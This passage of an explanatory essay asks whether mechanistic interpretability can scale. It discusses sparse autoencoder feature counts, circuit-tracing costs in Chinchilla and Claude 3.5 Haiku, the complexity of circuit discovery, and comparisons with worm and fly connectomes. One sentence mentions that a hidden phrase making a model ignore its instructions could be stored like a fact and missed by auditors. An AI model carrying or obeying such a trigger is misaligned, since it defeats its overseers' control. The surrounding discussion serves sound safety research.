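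Outside estimates of how many features Sonnet has vary widely. In a discussion of *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one commenter tried several rules of thumb. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's size, so the commenter guessed that it was about the size of Llama-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Squaring the model's width gave 67 million features, dividing its parameter count by its width gave 8.5 million, and dividing the information it might have memorised by 12 bits per feature gave 500 million.

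### One San Francisco or eleven

The last column of the table shows a more basic problem with counting entries. For the same model, the smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The number of San Francisco features depended on how large a dictionary the researchers chose to train.

A larger dictionary contains some concepts that a smaller one missed, as well as finer divisions of concepts it already had. Near the San Francisco entries, for example, Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake entries in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among the neighbouring entries in the smallest. Nobody can tell from the total number of entries how much of the increase is of each kind.

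The penalty on active entries can also shift the boundaries between entries. If a model has one feature for places in California and another for San Francisco, every mention of San Francisco activates both. Training can lower the SAE's penalty by adding the California direction to the San Francisco entry and leaving the California entry inactive for those mentions. The California entry will then respond to Fresno and San Diego but not to San Francisco. This effect, called feature absorption, leaves an entry with a sensible label but gaps that can't be predicted from it. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Tang and colleagues that traces mechanisms relevant to absorption to the SAE training objective.

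Labels can also mislead in the opposite way, by being too narrow. Templeton and colleagues found an entry that activated most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The essay *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time this entry is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. If so, the name "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" describes only the entry's strongest activations, and the entry represents something broader.

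Some of what a model represents does not divide naturally into dictionary entries. Shi and colleagues describe a model that tracks how many characters it has written, representing the count as a position along a curve in activation space. An SAE can only add up straight directions, so it has to approximate the curve with several of them, each covering part of the range. A larger dictionary can use more directions and follow the curve more closely. A person would probably count the number of characters so far as one concept, but the dictionary might have ten or fifty entries for it.

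In an extreme case from a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues, also described by Shi and colleagues, one SAE had 593 entries for a single direction in a model's activity. After the first position in a text, replacing the activity along that direction had essentially no effect on the model's output. But the activity along it varied a lot, so reproducing it accurately reduced the SAE's reconstruction error. Another SAE, trained to preserve the model's output as well as reconstruct its activity, had two entries for the same direction.

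These problems matter more because researchers lack a reliable test for whether an entry matches a unit that the model itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) showed that some common tests are weak. They trained SAEs on a small Google model, Gemma-2-2B, but either froze some parameters at their random starting values or let the feature directions move only slightly from theirs. According to Shi and colleagues, these SAEs scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict when entries are active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. Directions that had barely changed from random ones could therefore pass as interpretable features.

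The result means that good scores on the easier tests are not enough to justify treating the number of entries as a count of concepts. SAEs can still be useful, though. Other parts of the restricted SAEs still received training, and the fully trained SAEs did clearly better on a more demanding test by Makelov and colleagues, which required changing the behaviour of a particular circuit with few edits.

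Artificial data gives a more direct check, because researchers can build in the right answer. In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues discuss, Chanin found SAEs that detected when individual features were present with more than 99 percent accuracy, but without recovering the features' true directions. The average cosine between the learned and true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs.

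### Activity that no dictionary explains

SAEs also fail to reconstruct some of a model's activity, and researchers call this missing part dark matter. For Claude 3 Sonnet, it could be as much as 35 percent of the variance. If it consists of features that the dictionary was too small to include, the model could have far more concepts than the dictionary has entries.

Larger dictionaries reduce the unexplained share, but with diminishing returns. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters. As Shi and colleagues report it, the unexplained share *U* for a dictionary with *n* entries is:

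$$U = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

A dictionary with 16,000 entries would leave about 31 percent unexplained, one with a million would leave 22 percent, and one with a billion would leave 19 percent. The billion-entry figure is extrapolated well beyond the SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested. Gao and colleagues also found a curve that levels off above zero, but did not determine why.

There are several possible reasons, with different implications for the number of concepts:

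- Rare features may be missing from the dictionary, in which case the model has more features than the dictionary lists.
- Some activity may be dense, spread over so many directions at once that no sum of a few entries can reproduce it. More entries would not help, and it might not contain separate concepts at all.
- The training penalty makes active entries weaker than they should be, so an SAE leaves an error even for features that it has found correctly.
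- Dead entries contribute nothing, so the effective dictionary is smaller than it looks.

Engels and colleagues found that much of the leftover activity is not random. A linear formula could predict up to 72 percent of the variation in the errors from the model's original activations, though as little as 15 percent for some SAEs. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the errors consist only of rare features that a larger dictionary would capture, since a larger dictionary should then do noticeably better on some of those tokens.

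The size of the unexplained share is also a poor measure of its importance. For each word in a model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the model's activity that makes it more likely to produce that word at some later point. They then separated out the part of a concept's activity that they could build from 16 of these directions, which made up only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. When they swapped this part for the matching part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remaining activity instead did so in only 5 percent. Shi and colleagues note that the report is self-published and that they found no replication. If it is right, an SAE could reproduce most of the variance and still miss the part that matters most for the answer. It could also miss a third of the variance with very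 little effect on the answer.

Newer work has shifted from the activations in one layer to the computation across layers. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used a dictionary with 10 million entries to stand in for part of the computation in an 18-layer language model. Weighted by strength of contribution, paths through the dictionary's entries carried 61 percent of the influence on the model's output, and paths through the leftover errors carried 39 percent. Influence and variance are different measures, so this result does not show whether the newer dictionaries explain more than those for Sonnet did. It also does not give a better count of the model's concepts, because the researchers still chose the number of entries in advance.

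### More than one person, or more than everyone

The largest Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million live entries, nearly 300 times the 42,000 lemmas that Brysbaert and colleagues attribute to a 20-year-old. This ratio has little meaning. Templeton and colleagues found entries for famous people, countries, pieces of Python syntax and positions in a list. People know plenty of such things too, but a count of English lemmas leaves most of them out. Splitting also inflates the model's total, while the restriction to one layer and the lack of entries for some concepts, such as certain boroughs, reduce it, all by unknown amounts.

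The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that a large language model very probably has more concepts than any one person, if concepts are counted at the same level of detail for both. Sonnet, a mid-sized model from 2024, could already name all the London boroughs and tens of streets in many of them, and the dictionaries also contained entries on immunology, chemical elements, programming and many other subjects. No single person knows all of that. But somebody knows each of those streets, so a model can have more concepts than one person without having any that are new to humanity. The dictionaries give no reason to think that a model has more concepts than all people combined.

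The evidence is weaker for the premise's other claim, that the number of concepts grows as models become more capable. Templeton and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary but not the model. To measure growth in the model, researchers would have to apply the same method to weaker and stronger models and show that the extra entries were not just finer splits of the same concepts. Amodei writes that bigger models are more complicated, but gives no count. Adler and Shavit's results suggest that the number of features a network can compute rises with its parameter count. That makes growth plausible when developers build larger models, but better training can also make a model more capable without adding parameters.

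Reading the 12 million live entries at one minute each would take one person about a hundred years of full-time work. That would be true even if people had just as many concepts, so the comparison with people matters less here than it might seem.

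## How the work of tracing circuits grows

A list of features does not explain how a model works, because a circuit also includes the connections between features. The argument that understanding will stop scaling depends on the assumption that the work of understanding circuits grows at least as fast as the number of concepts. That work could grow much faster, since the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features.

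### From features to connections

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million entries, including dead ones. If all of them were live, one person spending a minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to read them. A thousand people could finish in about fifteen weeks, and at $100,000 a year each, the audit would cost about $28 million. Olah had imagined an audit of about this size, and the price looks affordable for a list of features.

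Examining the connections between features could take far longer. If two layers each have a dictionary of this size, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ pairs of features between them. At one minute per pair, examining them all would take about ten billion person-years, which is more than a year of full-time work for everyone on Earth.

Most of those pairs may not matter, though. If each of *N* features in one layer has *k* important connections to the next layer, people need to examine only *N* × *k* connections. The table shows how long that would take for 34 million features at one minute per connection.

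| Important connections per feature | Person-years | Time for 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,800 | 2.8 years |
| 100 | 28,000 | 28 years |
| 1,000 | 280,000 | 280 years |
| All 34 million | 9.6 billion | 9.6 million years |

The answer and the rate at which the work grows therefore depend mostly on how sparse the real connections are. When the number of features doubles, the work doubles if *k* stays at 100 but quadruples if every pair of features matters.

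Even in the sparse case, the work grows in proportion to the number of features, so the premise is true for anyone who examines features one at a time. It fails only if one explanation can cover many features or connections at once. But the premise is too weak for the argument, because a developer might be able to pay for work that grows in proportion to the model's size, though nobody could pay for work that grows with the square of its size.

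### Which connections matter

Researchers cannot read *k* directly from a model's parameters. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) computed the weights between millions of features in an 18-layer language model. Every layer of such a model reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers. Because the features' directions in this list overlap, nearly every feature has some connection to every later one.

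Many of the connections between features are interference, a side effect of the features overlapping. If two features are never active on the same text, even a large weight between them never affects the output. Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that makes the model more likely to name a game and found that many of its strongest connections led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

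To filter out interference, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

$$V'_{ij} = \frac{E[a_i a_j]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

*V*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the original weight from feature *i* to feature *j*, *a*<sub>*i*</sub> and *a*<sub>*j*</sub> are their activations, and *E* is the average over a large sample of text. If feature *j* is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens, and feature *i* is active at strength 1 on 50 of those, the connection keeps half its weight. The weight drops to zero if the two features are never active together.

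After this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. However, the method makes some extremely small weights look important, and it handles inhibition poorly. Its list of important connections also depends on the sample of text. A connection that matters only in a rare situation will look like interference if that situation never comes up in the sample, and such a connection could be the one that matters most for safety.

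### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In 2021, the largest well-understood circuit had only about 50,000 parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it finds the letter that goes with the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, but not how it knows which answer is correct.

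Chinchilla is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Transformers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of neurons that process the information at each token. Each of Chinchilla's 80 layers has 64 heads and one MLP, for a total of 5,200 components.

Apart from a scaling factor, a transformer's score for each possible next token is the sum of its components' contributions. The researchers could therefore measure every component's direct contribution in a single run. Over 128 questions, 45 components accounted for 80 percent of the total positive contribution to the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activity of these 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly switched to the first question's correct letter.

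It was harder to explain what the components compute. The researchers studied a group of heads that copy the correct letter to the end of the prompt. A head finds what to copy by comparing a query, computed from the current token, with a key for each earlier token. On ordinary questions, the researchers could reduce these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that the three dimensions represent a place in a list, such as "third item".

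To test the guess, the researchers changed the questions. Changing the punctuation between the answers had no significant effect, and neither did removing the opening sentence. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the reduced version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently represent both a place in a list and something specific to the letters A to D.

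Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work "very labor intensive". AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay critical of the field, describes a months-long effort that produced only a partial explanation. This criticism of the labor involved is fair, because the study covered one step of one narrow task and left most of the earlier circuit unexplored.

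The study provides less evidence about how the work grows with model size. Existing methods for locating important components worked on Chinchilla without much change. The researchers could not compare the circuit with a smaller model's version of it, because a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter only 26 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

### Attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku

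Two years later, Anthropic researchers traced circuits made of features in a commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method that Ameisen and colleagues had developed to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output token. Researchers make it as follows:

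1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute from their inputs. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. In tests on the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder led to the same next token as the original on half of the prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right without being very confident.
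3. For the prompt they want to study, they add a correction for everything the transcoder gets wrong. They also hold the attention heads to the pattern of copying that they had in the original run. The output now matches the original exactly.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying its activation by the weight between them. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The contributions add up to the later feature's total input.
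5. They prune the graph with an algorithm that keeps the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 percent.
6. They label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features with similar roles by hand.
7. They suppress or activate groups of features in the original model to see whether the effects match the graph.

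Lindsey and colleagues applied this to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph contained both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and a two-step path, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for saying the name of a capital to promote "Austin".

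The researchers then tested this on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals. They also used a similar prompt about Oakland to find the California features. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

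The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and Lindsey and colleagues say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Anthropic, understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

At three hours per graph and one success in four, each satisfying explanation would require about 12 hours of work, if failures take as long as successes. A thousand people working full time could explain about 170,000 prompts a year, though each explanation would cover only one token of one answer.

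A few hours is still much less than the earlier calculation would suggest. A pruned graph often has tens of thousands of connections, and reading 20,000 of them at a minute each would take 333 hours. Researchers avoid most of this work by treating a group of features as one unit. For example, the 18-layer model's graph for a made-up acronym had three features for the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. The researchers combined them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. This shortcut means the final diagram leaves out a lot, and researchers decide what to leave out partly by judgement.

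The time it takes to build one graph also depends on how many features are active, not directly on how many the model has. About a hundred transcoder features are active on each token. A model with ten times as many concepts might use no more of them to complete the Dallas prompt, and tracing that answer would then be no harder. But researchers would probably have to study many more prompts to cover everything the model can do.

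Longer prompts make each graph bigger. A 20-token prompt has about 2,000 active features, which form up to two million pairs. A 2,000-token chain of reasoning would have about 200,000 active features and up to 20 billion pairs. Anthropic says it will need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, to deal with the thousands of words in the reasoning of modern models.

Attribution graphs also have a limitation that more labour wouldn't remove. Researchers keep the attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In Chinchilla, the central step was certain heads picking out the correct letter, which an attribution graph would not explain.

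More people can now share the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that makes these graphs for popular open-weights models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### The mathematics of finding small circuits

People might avoid much of this labour if a computer could find the right circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the computing time for this task grows with the size of the network. They considered networks made of MLPs and treated a circuit as a subset of a network's neurons.

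One version of the problem starts with a network *M*, an input *x* and a maximum size *u*. The task is to find a circuit *C* with at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network:

$$C(x) = M(x), \qquad |C| \le u$$

Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run, but finding one can be very hard. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons, and each additional neuron doubles that number. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

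The problem gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Then even checking a proposed circuit is difficult, because 100 on-or-off inputs can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why some circuits match a model on a test set and then fail on other inputs.

They proved similar results for several other tasks, including finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output and a small set to patch. These tasks remain hard even in shallow networks, and many are also hard to approximate. For example, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

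Some easier versions of the problem are still useful. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron that the circuit is known to need. Researchers can find one by switching off neurons one after another until the output changes. The circuit that remained just before the change still works, and it needs the last neuron switched off. This takes at most one run per neuron. The circuit may contain many superfluous neurons, but researchers know that it works and know one neuron whose removal breaks it.

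The worst-case hardness results rule out a fast method that works on every possible network, including networks that training would never produce. Other NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice, such as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues point out that existing programs work reasonably well on satisfiability, and that researchers can translate the search for a single input's circuit into a satisfiability problem.

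Adolfi and colleagues focus on the worst case because, they say, too little is known about trained networks to justify a more favourable assumption. They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often produce conflicting or unfaithful circuits. That evidence is indirect, since a method can also fail because it uses polysemantic neurons as its units or because researchers tested it on too few kinds of input.

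The results also concern computing time rather than human effort. A small circuit might take a computer months to find and a person an hour to understand. People also rarely need the smallest circuit. Researchers learned how InceptionV1's car detector combines windows and wheels without first proving that it contained no superfluous neurons. The proofs therefore make it unlikely that researchers will find a general, guaranteed method for finding ideal circuits, but they don't show that understanding a typical circuit must become infeasible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues this line of work by automating circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

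### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Even with a perfect method for finding circuits, researchers would still face the problem of describing them briefly. An AI Frontiers essay argues that an account of a huge model can't be both detailed and short enough for a person to work with, though mechanistic interpretability researchers want both. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph-long explanation takes up less than a kilobyte, or roughly a billionth as much. The essay suggests that if so short an explanation could capture what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something far simpler.

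Researchers can shorten an explanation by keeping only the main patterns, but they lose the edge cases. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and the risks often lie in those situations. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

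In the Chinchilla study, Lieberum and colleagues summarised the letter-copying heads in seven lines of code. The code gives each item a number, finds the number of the correct one and copies its label. If this were a full description, the heads would work equally well with any labels, but they don't. The researchers expected the missing details to matter for odd inputs, such as a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D. They concluded that simple code may be good enough for a rough account of a circuit, but that a detailed account probably has to keep the underlying mathematics.

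This is a good argument against very short explanations of entire models but a weaker one against long explanations, and Olah never promised that a complete explanation would be short. He compared it with the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, or roughly a gigabyte of text. Reducing a terabyte to a gigabyte keeps one part in 1,000, while reducing it to a kilobyte keeps only one part in a billion. A long explanation can include many exceptions, which readers can look up when they need them.

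The comparison has limits. Programmers organised the kernel into separate files, with names and comments that help others read it, but researchers would first have to recover such an organisation from a network. Olah also made the comparison in 2019, when language models were much smaller, and a full account of a current model could be far longer than the kernel.

The total size of a model's weights probably overstates how much there is to explain. AI Frontiers mentions that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, so some of what those layers do must be redundant or matter only in unusual cases.

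A large part of what remains may be stored facts, which need less explanation than procedures. Haiku's graph for Oakland had the same form as its graph for Dallas, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. Someone who understands the procedure needs only a list of cities, states and capitals to cover the other capitals the model finds in this way.

Haiku's method of addition shows how much tracing work a general procedure can save. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the model adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the approximate size of the sum and others work out its last digit, which together give 95. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, whatever the tens digits are. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 but only 100 pairs of last digits, so the model can reuse a small table for many sums. When the researchers suppressed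 the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, with the tens digit unchanged.

Separating facts from procedures doesn't fully answer the worry about edge cases. A dangerous exception, such as a phrase that makes a model ignore its instructions, could be stored like any other fact. Researchers who understood only the general procedure would miss it, and they might have to search the whole list of facts to find it.

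### Repeated patterns

Procedures can also repeat, which is the clearest way for the work to grow more slowly than the number of features. Olah calls a pattern that recurs in many circuits a motif. According to 80,000 Hours, understanding motifs can sometimes simplify a network by an order of magnitude.

Its example is equivariance, in which a change to the input produces a matching change in the network's response. Suppose a network has ten curve detectors for ten orientations, and each receives input from ten line detectors, also for ten orientations, making 100 connections. If the strength of each connection depends only on the angle between the line and the curve, ten numbers describe all 100. Rotating the image shifts activity from one detector to the next, but the rule relating lines to curves stays the same.

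Olah also described a circuit in InceptionV1 that detects dogs' heads. One pathway builds a detector for heads that face left, and another does the same for heads that face right, so anyone who understands one pathway largely understands the other. The two pathways inhibit each other at each step, because a head can face only one way. The network then combines them into a detector that responds to heads facing either way.

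How much motifs help depends on how sparse the connections are. With 100 important connections per feature, a tenfold simplification would reduce the time for a thousand people from 28 years to less than three. If every pair mattered, it would reduce the time from 9.6 million years to 960,000. These examples of motifs also come from image classifiers, where rotation and reflection provide obvious symmetries. Language has fewer such symmetries, although the shared form of the Dallas and Oakland graphs suggests that it has repeated patterns of its own.

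Olah found that vision networks with different designs and training data developed many of the same features, and even the same circuits connecting them. If this also holds for language models, auditors can reuse much of their work on one model when they audit the next, rather than starting almost from scratch each time. Lieberum and colleagues left open whether other models choose the letter of a multiple-choice answer the same way Chinchilla does.

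## The comparison with worm, fly and human brains

Neuroscientists' experience tracing circuits suggests an argument for pessimism about scaling mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can work out the circuits of a simple animal such as a worm, but not those of the human brain, which is far larger and uses far more concepts. A model with more concepts than a person should therefore be even harder to understand.

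The argument combines three differences between a worm and a person. A human brain has more neurons and connections, it makes more distinctions, and the people who study it are no more intelligent than its owner. The first two differences give researchers more to analyse, and a larger set of concepts can also include more unfamiliar ones. But if a mind can only understand less intelligent minds, no amount of work would help, and interpretability would fail at around human-level intelligence even for a fairly small machine.

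The physicist Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, argues from both size and relative intelligence. A honeybee has about 1 billion synapses (connections between neurons), a cat 10 trillion and a person 100 trillion. PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, had 540 billion parameters, which put it between the bee and the cat. Schwartz expected language models to reach human scale within a few years, and concluded that hope of interpreting them would fade exponentially. In Schwartz's view, a far more advanced machine could not explain its ideas to people, just as people could not teach calculus to a cat.

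### The worm's 302 neurons

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. According to Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, making it took a decade of tracing neurons with felt-tip pens on printed microscope images. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, a 2011 update, notes that the 1986 diagram had a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly.

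Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, count the worm's neural connections as 6,393 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that affects the next, and 890 gap junctions, which pass electrical current directly. The total, 7,283, is about a seventh of the 50,000 parameters in the largest circuit researchers had carefully understood in an artificial network by 2021. Yet Sar and colleagues write that the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behaviour remains unresolved.

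One reason is that the diagram does not reliably show how strong a connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. People who model the worm commonly assume that 26 particular neurons inhibit others and that the rest excite them.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured the effects directly. They genetically modified worms so that a pulse of light could activate a single neuron while a fluorescent protein showed the activity of the others. Every 30 seconds they activated another neuron and recorded the responses across the head. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6 percent, activating one neuron reliably changed the other's activity, either directly or through neurons in between.

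They then compared the responses with a simulation based on the connectome. Pairs with strong simulated responses tended to have stronger measured responses, but the overall fit was worse than guessing the average response for every pair. The fit remained poor even when they adjusted the strength and sign of each connection in the connectome to match their measurements, without adding missing connections.

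Part of the explanation is that neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they are not wired to. The connectome predicted signals somewhat better in mutant worms that lack one of the main mechanisms for this. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that appear to communicate only this way. Their map of measured effects also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the connectome did.

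The worm is therefore a poor example of a simple system that circuit analysis has explained. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of its tiny nervous system for nearly forty years, and it has not been enough, but the diagram was missing part of the mechanism. This weakens the case for pessimism about artificial networks, whose parameters and activations include everything that passes from one neuron to another.

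Researchers can also predict some of what a worm does without explaining its circuits. The model in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Each experiment captures only some of the neurons, so the model simplifies by assuming that, for a given behaviour, each neuron's activity is independent of the others'. Its predictions meet part of Sharkey and colleagues' practical standard for understanding, but they do not show how one neuron drives the next.

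### What models of the fly predicted

The fruit fly is a better test of the effect of size. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the fly's brain, which has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm has. Many of these neurons are repeats, since they fall into more than 8,400 types, or roughly 17 neurons per type. Kyllmann and Keesey report that researchers can reduce about 10,000 neurons in the parts of the brain that process vision to a few hundred types, because the same column of cells repeats across the eye's field of view.

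In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the map into a simulation. Each simulated neuron keeps a running total of its inputs, which decays over time, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The researchers took almost all of the settings from the map and earlier work, and could adjust only how strongly a single synapse affects the next neuron.

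They used the simulation to find the circuit that makes a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, when it tastes sugar. Of 127,400 simulated neurons, 455 responded to a strong sugar signal. Among the 200 most active, 47 could each trigger the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis when activated alone. For 14 of those 47, silencing the neuron alone also weakened the response to sugar. By starting from one behaviour, they narrowed the search to a few dozen neurons.

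To check the simulation against real flies, the researchers used light to activate 106 cell types one at a time. The simulation had predicted that 11 of these types would lift the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would not, 4 did. The simulation was therefore right about 95 percent of the types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 87 percent, because most types don't lift the proboscis. The better evidence is that the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that do, with only one false alarm.

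The simulation missed a cell type called Phantom, which might work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. This may be because every simulated neuron is silent until something activates it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless other neurons are already active. The simulation also missed a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on the kind of chemical signalling that wiring diagrams leave out.

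Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the same settings to simulate 172,433 neurons from another fly's brain and nerve cord. They placed the simulation in a virtual body, with fixed rules for how smells activate the sensory neurons and how the motor neurons move the legs. Without training, the virtual fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources placed among obstacles. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept the number of connections each neuron had, it reached 18 percent.

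The simulation was less reliable for individual pathways. Only 7 of 15 pathways with known functions behaved as they should. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the jumping muscle's motor neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. In a region involved in learning, any odour activated 68 percent of the main cells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. To fix this, they had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15 percent of its original strength.

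However, a working simulation doesn't explain how a brain works. Mechanistic interpretability starts with an artificial neural network that anyone with its parameters can already run perfectly. Cases where the wiring suggested how a circuit works are more relevant. Kyllmann and Keesey describe one involving Dm3, a type of visual neuron that researchers had divided into two subtypes. The connections revealed a third, and from the pattern of all three, researchers proposed a circuit for detecting shapes, which later recordings supported. Still, Kyllmann and Keesey consider even simple brains a black box, and call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding them.

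The fly results don't fit a simple rule that bigger brains are harder to understand. Simulations based on the fly's wiring have made several accurate predictions, while those based on the worm's much smaller connectome fit the measured signals poorly. But Shiu and colleagues tested the fly simulations on two well-studied behaviours, while Randi and colleagues compared the worm's responses across almost its whole head. The worm's small size may also make it harder to understand in one respect, since Randi and colleagues suggest that drifting molecules may carry signals especially well over short distances.

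### From flies to mammals

Kyllmann and Keesey estimate that a mouse brain has about 700 times as many neurons as a fly's, and a human brain about 850,000 times as many. Researchers have mapped only pieces of either, including about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in a map published in 2025. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that mammalian cortex has less than one synapse per cubic micrometre, so a cubic millimetre could contain up to a billion synapses. They estimate that a whole fly brain has about 130 million, including those that their connectome does not assign to a pair of neurons.

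Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain, let alone measurements of how strongly each neuron affects the others. Size, number of concepts and lack of data all increase together from worm to fly to human, so the comparison cannot show which of them makes circuit analysis difficult. The human brain is therefore not a clear case of circuit analysis failing because a mind has too many concepts.

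*Neuronal “parts list” and wiring diagram for a visual system* recounts that the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel drew hypothetical circuits for the visual cortex in 1962. These circuits inspired convolutional networks, the family that includes InceptionV1. Researchers could trace how InceptionV1 detects a car while the corresponding wiring in the brain was still largely unmapped.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

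Complete data is not enough if researchers use the wrong methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether someone using these methods would arrive at that description.

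They used a simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor and change any of them.

First they disabled each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, in 1,560 cases none did, and in 186 cases just one game failed. Transistors carry out basic steps such as adding two digits, and a particular game may happen to need a step that the others don't. A researcher who saw these results might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors".

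The other methods found real patterns but did not explain them well:

- Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, just as some neurons in the visual cortex respond to certain images. The five examples that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting brightness.
- The average activity of different regions of the chip showed rhythms like brain waves. These were side effects of the computation.
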